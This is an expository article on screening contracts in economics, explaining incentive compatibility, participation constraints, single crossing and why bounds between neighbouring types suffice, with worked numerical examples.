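# Screening contracts with several agent types: how monotone tasks and rewards secure incentive compatibility and participation

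## What is a screening contract, and which conditions must its menu meet?

A screening contract is a menu of offers that one party, the principal, writes for another, the agent, who chooses one and does the work. The choice depends on something only the agent knows, which in the standard case is how costly the work is for it. Each offer, called an item, pairs a task x, an amount of work that both sides can observe and measure, with a money reward R. Screening contracts are part of contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to design incentives when one side knows more than the other.

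The principal first posts a menu, and the agent either takes one item or leaves. They do not negotiate, and the principal cannot change a reward after seeing which item the agent took. A menu can reveal information that a direct question would not. An agent asked about its costs has an incentive to say they are high, but its choice between a small job and a larger one with better pay may show whether they are.

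The agent's private characteristic is its type. Number the types from 1 to n, starting with the one for which work costs most, and let c_i stand for type i's cost per unit of task, so that c_1 > c_2 > … > c_n. From an item (x, R), type i gets a payoff of

R − c_i x.

A higher type is therefore more efficient. The principal knows the possible cost parameters and how common each is, but not which one she is facing. It makes little difference whether she deals with a single agent of unknown type or with many agents whose types occur in known proportions. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, allow both readings but note that, under the second, a principal who knew exactly how many agents of each type there were could work out the last agent's type by elimination once the others had chosen. They think such exact knowledge improbable in practice.

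In a screening contract, the agent has private information about itself, but the principal fully observes the task, so she can specify the amount of work in the contract and pay for exactly that. Under moral hazard, the agent's effort is hidden. The principal sees only results that effort makes more or less likely, so she has to tie pay to those results, as *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes.

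A problem of hidden information can look like one of hidden effort. Suppose a worker's effort turns into output with no element of luck, and the employer sees the output but does not know how able the worker is. This is a problem of hidden information, because the employer can put the output itself in the contract. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, gives the usual name for it, "false moral hazard". He also warns about the label "adverse selection", which many authors use for screening models. The term comes from insurance, where the most generous policy attracts the customers who cost the insurer most. This does not happen in the basic screening model, where a unit of work is worth the same to the principal whoever does it.

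### Three types, and a principal who can see them

Suppose there are three types with cost parameters 3, 2 and 1, and a task x is worth 12x − x² to the principal. Each additional unit of work is then worth less than the one before.

Suppose she can see each agent's type. She then has no reason to pay more than the work costs the agent, so she offers type i a reward of c_i x, which leaves the agent with a payoff of zero, just enough to accept. Her own payoff is 12x − x² − c_i x. She raises the task until one more unit adds as much value as it costs, at 12 − 2x = c_i, or x = 6 − c_i/2.

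| Type | Cost per unit | Task | Reward | Value of the task | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 33.75 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 35.75 | 30.25 |

Economists call this the full-information menu, or the first best. The tasks are efficient, meaning that no other amounts of work would create a larger total gain, and the principal keeps all of that gain.

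Now suppose she cannot see types and posts the same three items for anyone to choose from. The next table shows each type's payoff from each item.

| | Item 1: task 4.5, reward 13.5 | Item 2: task 5, reward 10 | Item 3: task 5.5, reward 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (cost 3) | 0 | −5 | −11 |
| Type 2 (cost 2) | 4.5 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Type 3 (cost 1) | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Agents of every type take item 1, whatever their costs, because it requires the least work and pays the most. The full-information menu pays efficient agents less for doing more work, so it works only if the principal can stop them from taking an item meant for another type.

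She keeps 20.25 from each agent, whatever its type. On type 3 that is 10 less than before. The agent gets 9 of that 10, and the remaining 1 is lost to both because an agent with a cost of 1 now does 4.5 units of work instead of the efficient 5.5. On type 2 she loses 4.75, of which the agent gets 4.5.

The full-information menu would fail even without the falling rewards. If type i takes the item meant for type j, it receives c_j x_j and bears a cost of c_i x_j, so its payoff is (c_j − c_i)x_j. This is positive whenever type j is less efficient and has any work to do. With cost parameters of 8 and 7, for instance, the efficient tasks are 2 and 2.5 and the rewards are 16 and 17.5, so more work brings more pay. The agent with a cost parameter of 7 still prefers the smaller task, which gives it a payoff of 2, while its own item gives it 0.

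*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) describes the same problem for a seller with two kinds of customer. If she could tell them apart, she would offer each kind a different quality, at a price just below the most that kind would pay. If she offers both versions to everyone, the customers who care more about quality switch to the cheaper version, because the better one is priced to leave them almost no gain. She can separate the two groups only by giving these customers a better deal.

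### The conditions

A working menu must meet two conditions for every type. The item meant for type i is (x_i, R_i), and the payoff from walking away (the outside option) is set to zero.

The first test is participation, which the literature also calls individual rationality, or IR. Each type must do at least as well with its own item as with its outside option:

R_i − c_i x_i ≥ 0, for every i.

The second is incentive compatibility, or IC. Each type must do at least as well with its own item as with any other item on the menu:

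R_i − c_i x_i ≥ R_j − c_i x_j, for every i and every j other than i.

The right-hand side uses the cost parameter c_i, not c_j, because an agent that takes another type's item gets that type's task and reward but does the work at its own cost.

The full-information menu meets the participation conditions with equality, since each type's payoff from its own item, shown on the diagonal of the payoff table, is zero. Three of the six IC conditions fail. Type 2 prefers item 1 to its own item, and type 3 prefers both item 1 and item 2 to its own. In each case, a type prefers the item meant for a less efficient type. Economists call the conditions that rule this out downward constraints. The upward constraints, which keep a type from taking the item of a more efficient type, all hold with strict inequality.

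Both tests use weak inequalities, so an agent that is indifferent takes the item meant for it. In the example, type 1 is indifferent between item 1 and walking away, and the argument above relies on it staying. This assumption makes little difference. Dütting and colleagues defend the same convention for hidden effort on the grounds that a small change in the payments would make the agent's preference strict.

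The assumption that every type has an outside option of zero matters more, because an agent that is unusually good at this job may well have better offers elsewhere.

With n types there are n participation conditions and n(n − 1) incentive conditions, n² in all. Three types give 9 conditions, and a hundred give 10,000. The principal must choose the best 2n numbers for her menu while satisfying every condition, and so far we have no way to tell which conditions she can safely ignore.

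### Why one item per type is enough

The count is for a menu with one item per type. By the revelation principle, the principal gains nothing from a more elaborate procedure, such as posting a hundred items for three types, asking for documents, or bargaining over several rounds. She can bring about any tasks and rewards that such a procedure would produce by offering a menu of one item per type from which each type willingly picks its own.

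To prove this, take any procedure and let each type play it as well as it can. Each type ends up with a task and a reward. Offer these n pairs as a menu. Type i does not prefer type j's pair to its own, because it could have had that pair under the old procedure by behaving as type j did, and it chose otherwise. The menu is therefore incentive compatible. If each type was free to leave the old procedure and did not, participation holds as well.

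The broken menu from the example illustrates the principle. It offered three different items, but every agent chose the one with a task of 4.5 and a reward of 13.5. A menu that assigns this item to all three types has the same result and meets all nine conditions. Several types can therefore share an item, which economists call pooling or bunching.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several others, including Roger Myerson, extended it by the end of that decade. The same text describes the one-item-per-type scheme as a tool of analysis that real institutions aren't expected to resemble. Finding the best such scheme is often straightforward, and the researcher then translates it into something more realistic, such as a price list.

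The principle holds only under certain conditions, and the lecture notes on contract theory at MIT OpenCourseWare identify commitment as the key one. Suppose the principal wants type 3 to do 5.5 units of work while item 1 is also on offer. Item 1 is worth 9 to this type, so she must promise a reward of at least 14.5. Once the agent has taken the larger job, she knows that its cost is 1 per unit and that a reward of 5.5 would have been enough. If she could then break her promise, an agent that expected her to do so would take item 1 and hide its type. The notes add that the principle does not apply when the parties can renegotiate, and that it has no straightforward counterpart when one agent works for two principals at once.

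The principal could also offer a lottery over tasks. Carroll notes that this helps her in some screening problems, but it cannot help in the running example. The agent's payoff is linear in the task, so each type values a random task the same as its average. The principal's value 12x − x² is concave, so she prefers getting the average task with certainty.

### Where the model comes from

The basic observation is much older than the theory. Carroll quotes Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French civil engineer, on why railway companies ran third-class carriages without roofs. A roof would have cost a few thousand francs. Dupuit thought the companies left it off to keep passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. In the terms above, they were making sure that a downward constraint held.

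The modern literature on screening starts with a tax problem in Mirrlees (1971), *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*. The government would like to tax people according to their earning ability but cannot see it. Mirrlees mentions possible signs of ability, such as degrees or apparent IQ, and settles on income as the most natural one. The government announces how much a person may consume for each amount of labour supplied, and everyone picks a point on that schedule, which is a menu with a continuous range of items. The menu has no participation condition, because Mirrlees supposes that nobody can emigrate, which he calls "another assumption one would rather not make". His government also maximises social welfare, whereas the principal in the running example pursues only her own gain.

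Mussa and Rosen applied the approach to a monopolist's product line, with quality in place of labour. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982), the agent is a firm and the principal is its regulator, who sets the price and a subsidy according to the cost that the firm reports. The paper requires that the firm's profit not be negative (IR) and that the firm have no incentive to misreport its cost (IC). Of the early papers, this one is closest in its setting to the running example.

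Maskin and Riley then showed that such problems belong to one family. Their main subject is a monopolist who sells different quantities to buyers with private tastes, but they observe that the model also covers, "without modification", an employer who pays workers by output. Suppose a worker of type v bears a cost C(q; v) to produce q units, each worth m to the employer, who pays her Q in total. The worker gains Q − C(q; v) and the employer gains mq − Q. The payment cancels when these gains are added, leaving the total surplus mq − C(q; v). The worker's gain is therefore the total surplus minus the employer's gain, just as a buyer's gain is the surplus from the sale minus the seller's profit. Their one addition, in a footnote, is that the worker takes part only if the job gives her more than some reservation level of utility.

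The step also works when the value of output is curved, as in the running example, where the agent's payoff is (12x − x² − c_i x) minus the principal's share (12x − x² − R). Theorems about buyers therefore also apply to workers, and much of what economists know about paying agents with private costs comes from papers about selling things. The keenest buyer in those papers corresponds to the agent with the lowest cost. Papers on regulation often number the types the other way round, so that the highest type has the highest cost. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, this only reverses the direction in which the task changes with type.

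## What does single crossing assume, and why must tasks and rewards then rise together?

The full-information menu failed because it paid efficient agents less for doing more work. Every incentive-compatible menu must pay more for more work. If the types also satisfy an assumption called single crossing, a more efficient type never does less work than a less efficient one.

Single crossing means that we can rank the types so that a higher type always needs less extra reward for any given increase in the task. The running example satisfies this because one more unit of work costs type 1 an extra 3, type 2 an extra 2 and type 3 an extra 1, however much work the agent is already doing. Sinander (2019) notes in *The converse envelope theorem* that the exact formulation varies between papers. Three versions are common, and they are almost equivalent for an agent whose payoff is the reward minus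 a cost.

### Indifference curves that cross once

In a graph with the task x on the horizontal axis and the reward R on the vertical axis, an indifference curve joins all the items that give one type the same payoff. For type i and a payoff of u, it is the line R = u + c_i x, which has slope c_i. An agent of type i prefers any item above the line to any item on it.

Type 1's lines have a slope of 3 and type 3's have a slope of 1, so a line of one type can meet a line of the other only once. Starting from the item with a task of 4.5 and a reward of 13.5, type 1 needs a reward of 16.5 to do 5.5 units instead, and type 3 needs 14.5. If the principal offers 15.5 for the larger task, type 3 takes it and type 1 stays where it is, which is possible only because the two types need different amounts of extra pay for the same extra work.

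### Extra cost that falls with type

Costs need not be proportional to the task. Let C(x, i) be the cost of task x to type i, so that its payoff is R − C(x, i). Single crossing then requires that, for any two tasks x′ > x and any type j ranked above type i,

C(x′, j) − C(x, j) < C(x′, i) − C(x, i).

Take one curve for each type, R = u + C(x, i) and R = w + C(x, j). They meet where C(x, i) − C(x, j) = w − u. Under the inequality, the left-hand side strictly increases with x, so it equals w − u for at most one value of x.

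The converse also holds if costs are continuous. Suppose no curve of type i meets a curve of type j twice. Then the gap C(x, i) − C(x, j) never takes the same value twice, so, being continuous, it either rises throughout or falls throughout. One of the two types therefore always has the lower extra cost. These pairwise comparisons give a single ranking of the types, because if j's extra cost is always below i's, and k's is always below j's, then k's is always below i's.

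When costs are smooth, it is easier to check marginal cost, the cost of a little more work. The extra cost of going from x to x′ is the integral of marginal cost between them, so if marginal cost is lower for higher types at every task, the extra cost is lower too. If type is a continuous variable t, the test is the sign of a cross-partial derivative:

∂²C/∂x∂t < 0.

Economists call this the Spence-Mirrlees condition, after Michael Spence and James Mirrlees. The weak version also allows zero. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, states that for smooth functions the weak version is equivalent to extra costs that never rise with type. Rochet and Stole, in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, interpret the condition for buyers as demand curves that never intersect, and the same holds for workers' marginal cost curves.

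### The ordinal version

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, asked when the best choice in an optimisation problem rises with one of its parameters. Their single-crossing property is ordinal, meaning it depends only on which options an agent prefers, not on how strongly the agent prefers them.

Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, apply single crossing to pairs of an outcome x and a reward R. Suppose x′ > x. If some type likes (x′, R′) at least as much as (x, R), every higher type must too, and if that type strictly prefers (x′, R′), every higher type must also strictly prefer it. Both conditions must hold for all rewards R and R′.

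With a payoff of R − C(x, i), single crossing is equivalent to the extra cost of the larger item never rising with type. If the rewards make type i indifferent between the two items, R′ − R equals its extra cost. Under single crossing, a higher type must then like the larger item at least as much as the smaller one, so its extra cost can't exceed R′ − R. Conversely, if a higher type's extra cost is no larger than type i's, any raise in reward that is enough for type i is also enough for the higher type.

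Checking the ordinal property on costs alone can mislead. Without pay, every agent prefers less work, so the property holds trivially, even if we number the types backwards, with the least efficient at the top. But if one more unit of work adds 2.5 to the reward, the agents with cost parameters of 1 and 2 accept it and the agent with a cost parameter of 3 refuses, so the property fails under the backwards numbering. *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2012) describes the general problem that the sum of two functions with the ordinal property need not have it. The condition on extra cost avoids this problem because any reward schedule adds the same amount to every type's payoff.

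Single crossing can also be checked by holding two items fixed and comparing types. Moving from the item (4.5, 13.5) to (5.5, 16) changes the payoff by 2.5 − c_i, which is −0.5 for type 1, 0.5 for type 2 and 1.5 for type 3, so the sign changes once across the types. *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) defines single crossing this way, without first ordering the options, and shows that the types choosing any given option then form an interval. If types 1 and 3 are both willing to pick an item, so is type 2.

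### Which costs qualify, and which do not

Take C(x, i) = c_i x + x², where each extra unit of work is more tiring than the last. Going from 4 units to 5 raises the three types' costs by 12, 11 and 10. The x² term adds 9 for everyone, so the ranking depends only on c_i. Any other cost common to all types likewise leaves the ranking unchanged.

Single crossing fails if one agent is cheaper for small increases in work and another for large ones, or if one is cheaper at low workloads and another at high workloads, because such agents have no consistent ranking. Set-up costs can cause this. Sarver considers a firm that pays a fixed cost only if it produces anything, and finds that the weak version of the condition holds only if neither the fixed cost nor the marginal cost rises with the type. A printer with expensive set-up and cheap copies therefore can't be ranked against one with cheap set-up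 and expensive copies. The set-up cost matters for incentive compatibility only when the menu includes an item with no work, because it cancels out in comparisons between items that all require some work. It still affects participation in either case.

Single crossing is a restrictive assumption. Rochet and Stole point out that a finite set of types can always be numbered from 1 to n, but single crossing may not hold under that numbering. They think several dimensions of private information are essential in most applications, and compare the profession's reliance on a single one to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because that is where the light is. Maskin and Riley also named the single parameter as one of two assumptions crucial to their method. The other is that buyers are neutral towards income risk and their wealth does not affect their demand.

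### When the private parameter multiplies the reward

Some agents differ in how much they value the reward, and not in how costly they find the work. Suppose type i's payoff is θ_i R − c x, where θ_i is positive and private and c is the same for everyone. The extra cost of a larger task is then identical across types, so a test on cost alone would suggest that single crossing fails. But divide the payoff by θ_i:

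R − (c/θ_i)x.

Dividing a type's payoff by a positive number does not change which item the type prefers or whether an item is better than an outside option of zero. The ratio c/θ_i therefore acts as the cost parameter c_i. With c = 6 and θ equal to 2, 3 and 6, the ratios are 3, 2 and 1, as in the running example.

If an agent's cost per unit of work, c_i, and its value per unit of reward, θ_i, are both private, the types rank by c_i/θ_i, with lower ratios ranking higher. An agent with a cost of 4 and a value of 4 has a ratio of 1, so it ranks above an agent with a cost of 2 and a value of 1, whose ratio is 2, even though its cost is twice as high. Two private characteristics can therefore reduce to one if they affect the agent's choice only through their ratio.

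Tian and Hu state the Spence-Mirrlees condition using the ratio of the marginal utility of the outcome to the marginal utility of money. This ratio is the slope of the indifference curve, the reward that just compensates the agent for one more unit of work. Stated this way, the condition also covers payoffs that are not linear in money.

Papers about selling make the same assumption with the opposite sign. A buyer who pays T for quantity q gets utility θ_i q − T, and θ_i is larger for a buyer who values the good more. The cross-partial derivative of this utility with respect to q and θ_i is positive, while that of the worker's cost is negative.

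| Setting | Payoff | A type ranks higher if it has | Its indifference curves are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost | R − c_i x | a lower c_i | flatter |
| Private value of the reward | θ_i R − c x | a higher θ_i | flatter |
| Both private | θ_i R − c_i x | a lower c_i/θ_i | flatter |
| Buyer with private taste | θ_i q − T | a higher θ_i | steeper, with T on the vertical axis |

Dividing by θ_i puts payoffs in units of reward, so an outside option worth u to every type becomes u/θ_i, which differs between types.

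### Why tasks must rise

Take any incentive-compatible menu and any two types i and j. Type i must not prefer j's item, and type j must not prefer i's:

R_i − c_i x_i ≥ R_j − c_i x_j

R_j − c_j x_j ≥ R_i − c_j x_i.

Add the two lines. Both rewards appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

(c_j − c_i)(x_i − x_j) ≥ 0.

If i is the higher type, c_j − c_i is positive, so x_i − x_j can't be negative, which means the more efficient type does at least as much work.

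Suppose the principal tries to break this rule by giving type 2 a task of 5 and type 3 a task of 4. The reward for item 2 must then be at least 2 higher than the reward for item 3 to keep type 2 from taking the lighter task, but at most 1 higher to keep type 3 from taking the heavier one, so no pair of rewards meets both conditions.

The proof is the same for general costs. Adding the two conditions gives

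C(x_i, j) − C(x_j, j) ≥ C(x_i, i) − C(x_j, i).

If the higher type i had the smaller task, incentive compatibility would require type i's extra cost of moving up to x_j to be at least as large as type j's, but single crossing rules that out.

Maskin and Riley's graphical argument about buyers also applies to workers. Consider type 1's indifference curve through the item it chooses. No other item on the menu lies above this curve, or type 1 would have taken it. Type 2's curve through the same point is flatter, and type 2 chooses an item on or above that flatter curve. Apart from type 1's item, the only points that are on or below type 1's curve and on or above type 2's lie to the right, where the task is larger.

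### Why rewards must rise with tasks

Now suppose that x_i > x_j. The first of the two incentive conditions rearranges to

R_i − R_j ≥ c_i(x_i − x_j) > 0.

The larger task must have the larger reward, or the agent doing it would switch to the smaller task. If the tasks are equal, the rewards must be equal too, since both types would otherwise choose the higher reward.

This step assumes only that work is costly, c_i > 0. It doesn't compare costs across types, so it holds even when the types have no ranking. Single crossing then determines which type gets the larger task.

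Single crossing may also hold while rewards fall as tasks grow, if some agents enjoy the work. Suppose type 1 has a cost of 1 per unit and type 2 a cost of −1, and the menu offers a task of 1 with a reward of 1 and a task of 3 with no reward. Type 1 gets 0 from the small task and −3 from the large one, while type 2 gets 2 and 3. Each type therefore takes the item meant for it, and type 2 does three times as much work as type 1 for no reward.

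When the private parameter multiplies the reward, the proof can start with rewards instead of tasks. With payoff θ_i R − c x, adding the two incentive compatibility conditions for types i and j cancels the tasks and leaves (θ_i − θ_j)(R_i − R_j) ≥ 0. Rewards therefore rise with type, and tasks must rise with them, because nobody would choose the smaller of two rewards unless it came with less work.

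### Ties and shared items

The proof that tasks rise needs strict single crossing. If two types have the same cost parameter, their incentive compatibility conditions add up to 0 ≥ 0, which doesn't restrict the tasks. For example, if both types have a cost of 2 per unit, each gets a payoff of 2 from a task of 4 with a reward of 10 and from a task of 5 with a reward of 12, so the principal can give the larger task to either type.

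Under the weak version, tasks can be out of order only when there is such indifference, as Sarver's proof of a theorem by Donald Topkis shows. Suppose the lower type chooses the larger of two items and the higher type chooses the smaller. The lower type's gain from choosing the larger item over the smaller is then at least zero. By weak single crossing, the higher type's gain is at least as great, but it can't be more than zero because that type chose the smaller item. Both gains must therefore be zero.

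Even strict single crossing makes tasks rise only weakly, because x_i = x_j always satisfies the inequality, so types can pool on the same task. Suppose the principal pays 2.5 per unit for the first 5 units and 0.5 for each unit after that. Types 2 and 3 both stop at 5 units, where the pay schedule has a kink, although the work is twice as costly for one as for the other. On a smooth schedule, an agent who chooses a task between the extremes works until the pay for a little more work equals its marginal cost, so two types with different marginal costs at such a task can't both choose it. *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics* (Edlin and Shannon, 1995) uses first-order conditions of this kind, with a stronger differential form of single crossing, to obtain choices that rise strictly.

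### A necessary condition only

These proofs show that a menu that works must be monotone, but not that every monotone menu works. If the tasks stay at 4.5, 5 and 5.5 and the rewards are 13.5, 13.6 and 13.7, both rise with type, yet all three types take the first item, as they did with the full-information menu. If the rewards are 13.5, 17 and 21 instead, all three take the last item. Sinander calls the result that only increasing allocations are possible "straightforward" and says that the substance lies in showing that every increasing allocation is possible. To make a monotone menu work, the principal needs to know how fast the rewards should rise.

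## When are monotone tasks and rewards enough?

Monotone tasks and rewards are enough only if each increase in reward from one item to the next is large enough that the more efficient of the two neighbouring types will take the larger task, and small enough that the less efficient type will keep the smaller one. If every neighbouring pair meets both requirements, no type gains by taking any other item on the menu, however distant.

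For types with c_1 > c_2 > … > c_n, the exact result is that a menu is incentive compatible if and only if, for every i from 2 to n,

c_i(x_i − x_{i−1}) ≤ R_i − R_{i−1} ≤ c_{i−1}(x_i − x_{i−1}).

The left-hand side is what the extra work costs type i, and the right-hand side is what it would cost type i − 1. In *Motivating Smartphone Collaboration in Data Acquisition and Distributed Computing*, Duan, Kubo and colleagues (2014) prove a version of this for a company that pays smartphone owners to run computations on their phones. The owners' types differ in their cost per unit of computing.

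### How much each reward must rise

The two bounds are the incentive conditions of two neighbours, rearranged. Type i must not prefer item i − 1, so

R_i − c_i x_i ≥ R_{i−1} − c_i x_{i−1}.

Collecting the rewards on one side gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from the requirement that type i − 1 must not prefer item i. Every incentive-compatible menu therefore meets both bounds, which is the easy half of the theorem.

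Keep the cost parameters 3, 2 and 1, and let the tasks be 1, 2 and 4.

| Step | Extra work | Smallest increase in reward | Largest increase in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 to item 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Item 2 to item 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the principal pays 3 for the first item, which just covers type 1's cost. Rewards of 3, 5 and 7 then rise by 2 each time, which is within both ranges. The payoffs are:

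| | Item 1: task 1, reward 3 | Item 2: task 2, reward 5 | Item 3: task 4, reward 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (cost 3) | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Type 2 (cost 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Type 3 (cost 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

No type prefers another item to its own, although types 2 and 3 are each indifferent between their own item and the one below it.

If the last two rewards are lowered so that the menu pays 3, 4 and 6, tasks and rewards still rise together, and no type does better by walking away, since the three payoffs are 0, 0 and 2. But the reward rises by only 1 from the first item to the second, and the extra unit of work costs type 2 twice that. Type 2 therefore takes the first item, which gives it 1, over its own, which gives it 0. This violates one of the nine conditions, and the other eight hold.

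Rewards can also rise too fast. If the rewards are 3, 7 and 10, the first increase is 4, and type 1 switches to item 2, which gives it a payoff of 1.

Whether a list of rewards is acceptable depends on the tasks that go with it. Rewards of 3, 4 and 6 would work with tasks of 1, 1.5 and 3, because the extra half unit in the second task costs type 2 exactly 1, which equals the rise in reward from 3 to 4.

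The distance between the two bounds is (c_{i−1} − c_i)(x_i − x_{i−1}), so the principal can choose a reward from a wider range when neighbouring types differ more in cost or in task.

### Why checking neighbours is enough

The harder half of the theorem is that the bounds rule out every deviation, even though they compare only neighbouring types. If the bounds hold, no type prefers a neighbour's item to its own. As already shown, this is possible only if the tasks rise with type.

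Take any type i and any item j below its own. The difference between the two rewards is the sum of the steps between them:

R_i − R_j = (R_{j+1} − R_j) + … + (R_i − R_{i−1})

≥ c_{j+1}(x_{j+1} − x_j) + … + c_i(x_i − x_{i−1})

≥ c_i(x_{j+1} − x_j) + … + c_i(x_i − x_{i−1})

= c_i(x_i − x_j).

The second line applies the lower bound to each step. The third line replaces every cost parameter with c_i, the smallest of them. This step uses monotonicity, which ensures that no task difference is negative, so the replacement cannot increase the sum. Comparing the first expression with the last gives R_i − c_i x_i ≥ R_j − c_i x_j, so type i does not prefer item j to item i.

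For an item j above type i's own, the upper bounds do the same job:

R_j − R_i ≤ c_i(x_{i+1} − x_i) + … + c_{j−1}(x_j − x_{j−1}) ≤ c_i(x_j − x_i).

Here c_i is the largest cost parameter in the sum, so replacing the others with it can only increase the total. Type i would need at least c_i(x_j − x_i) in extra reward to move up to item j, and the reward increases by no more than that.

Moving from item 1 to item 2 raises the reward enough to compensate type 2 for the extra work. The same work costs type 3 less, so type 3 gains from the move too. As an agent moves up the menu, its payoff never falls before it reaches its own item and never rises after that, as the rows of the payoff table show.

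Duan and colleagues prove the result by induction. They start with a menu for type 1 alone and add one type at a time, checking that the newcomer wants none of the old items and that none of the old types wants the new one. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, work with payoffs instead of rewards. Write U_i = R_i − c_i x_i for what type i gets from its own item. The reward bounds then become

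(c_{i−1} − c_i)x_{i−1} ≤ U_i − U_{i−1} ≤ (c_{i−1} − c_i)x_i.

In this form it is easy to see how much slack the distant conditions have. When the cost parameters are 1 apart, as in Laffont and Martimort's equally spaced case, the two lower bounds add up to U_3 − U_1 ≥ x_1 + x_2. The direct condition that keeps type 3 away from item 1 is only U_3 − U_1 ≥ 2x_1, which is weaker because x_2 is at least x_1. With tasks of 1 and 2, the neighbours' conditions require a difference of 3 and the direct condition requires 2. (Laffont and Martimort call these constraints "upward", because an agent that takes a lower type's item is overstating its cost.)

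They compare single crossing to concavity in an ordinary maximisation problem, where checking nearby points is enough to confirm a global maximum. Without single crossing, they write, the researcher must consider every combination of constraints that might bind, even in a finite problem, and this soon requires numerical methods.

Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, asks the same question for a much wider range of problems, including voting and matching without money, and draws a practical conclusion that also applies here. Suppose the principal can inspect agents well enough to catch large lies but not small ones, so that each agent can take only its own item or a neighbouring one. Such inspection doesn't widen her choice of menus, because a menu that deters the small lies already deters the large ones.

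### What the tasks must do if some bounds are missing

Duan and colleagues include rising tasks and rewards as a separate condition in their theorem. This condition is redundant when work is costly, because the two bounds together imply it.

Other papers keep only the lower bounds, which do not imply monotonicity. Suppose types 1, 2 and 3 have tasks of 4, 1 and 2 and rewards of 12, 6 and 7. Every downward condition between neighbours holds, since type 2 gets 4 from either its own item or item 1, and type 3 gets 5 from either its own item or item 2. But type 3 would get 8 from item 1. The proof's summation fails here because the task falls from item 1 to item 2, and type 3 values that reduction less than type 2 does.

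Yoon (2026), in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, derives exactly what the downward conditions require when tasks may be out of order. He studies an auction in which bidders can understate their values but not overstate them. In terms of costs, the payoff of any type i must exceed that of any lower type j by at least a sum with one term for each step from j to i. The term for the step from type t to type t + 1 is the cost difference between those two types times the largest task given to any type from j to t. In the example, the largest task is 4 at both steps from type 1 to type 3. Type 1 gets 0, so type 3 must get at least 4 + 4 = 8, which is exactly what it gets from item 1.

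Rising tasks and the lower bounds are not enough, even together. The menu that pays 3, 7 and 10 for tasks of 1, 2 and 4 meets both requirements, but it is not incentive compatible because type 1 prefers a larger task than the one meant for it. In *Discrete Screening*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) treat the downward and upward conditions in separate lemmas. If tasks rise, the conditions between neighbouring types in each direction imply all the other conditions in that direction.

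If every reward step equals its lower bound and the tasks rise, the upper bounds hold automatically, because the same extra work costs the less efficient neighbour more. Maskin and Riley use the conditions in this form, which is the natural one for a principal who wants to pay as little as possible.

Carroll gives an example of why a test in one direction can mislead. There are two outcomes and no money, and the rule gives each person the outcome they like less. Anyone with a strict preference would gain by reporting the opposite preference, but a sufficiently small misreport doesn't change their outcome, so nobody gains from one. His theorems therefore require both that a type not want to imitate its near neighbours and that those neighbours not want to imitate it.

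Monotonicity also becomes a separate condition again when two types have the same cost. Suppose the cost parameters are 3, 3 and 1, with tasks of 2, 1 and 1 and rewards of 6, 3 and 3. Both neighbouring pairs meet their bounds with equality, but type 3 gets a payoff of 2 from its own item and 4 from item 1. Duan and colleagues avoid the problem by merging types that have the same cost. Requiring tasks to rise would also rule this menu out.

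### Costs that are not proportional to the task

The theorem carries over to any cost function C(x, i) that satisfies single crossing. The bounds become

C(x_i, i) − C(x_{i−1}, i) ≤ R_i − R_{i−1} ≤ C(x_i, i−1) − C(x_{i−1}, i−1).

They still compare what the extra work costs the two neighbours. Single crossing again forces the tasks to rise, and the proof that the constraints between neighbours are enough adds up the steps as before. Instead of replacing c_k with c_i, it now replaces type k's extra cost for a step with type i's. By single crossing, this does not increase the sum for types below i.

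With the cost C(x, i) = c_i x + x², for example, the reward must rise by between 5 and 6 from task 1 to task 2, and by between 14 and 16 from task 2 to task 4. The x² term raises the first range by 3 and the second by 12 without changing their widths. A cost that all types share therefore makes the menu more expensive but leaves the principal as much freedom in setting the increases.

If the private parameter multiplies the reward, the ratio c/θ_i takes the place of c_i and the original bounds apply unchanged.

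The necessary half of the theorem assumes that every type can do every task. In the model of Duan and colleagues, each type of phone has a maximum workload, perhaps because of its battery, but the incentive conditions cover all pairs of types regardless of these limits. Suppose types 1 and 2 in the example could do at most 3 units. Neither could then take item 3, so with a reward of 5 for item 2, the principal could pay any amount of 7 or more for item 3. The bounds would still guarantee a menu that works, but they would exclude some other menus that also work.

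### One participation condition instead of n

If a menu is incentive compatible and type 1 is willing to take part, so is every other type. For any type i,

R_i − c_i x_i ≥ R_1 − c_i x_1 ≥ R_1 − c_1 x_1 ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because type i prefers its own item to item 1. The second holds because type i can do task 1 at no greater cost than type 1 can. The third is type 1's participation condition. An efficient agent can therefore do the least efficient type's job for the same pay, which is at least as good as leaving.

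Francetich and Schipper reach the same conclusion by moving up one type at a time, which also shows that payoffs never fall as types become more efficient. If type 1 has any work to do, every higher type gets strictly more than its outside option. Economists call this excess an information rent because the agent earns it only by having private information.

The argument relies on two assumptions. One is that every type has the same outside option. If every type could earn u elsewhere, the principal would add u to every reward, and the steps would not change. But if type 3 alone had an outside offer worth 4, it would reject the menu that pays 3, 5 and 7, because that menu gives it only 3.

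The other assumption is that higher types have a lower total cost at every task. Single crossing alone does not imply this, because it concerns only the cost of additional work. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, also assumes that doing nothing has zero cost for every type. The total cost of a task is then the extra cost of moving up from zero, which single crossing implies is lower for higher types.

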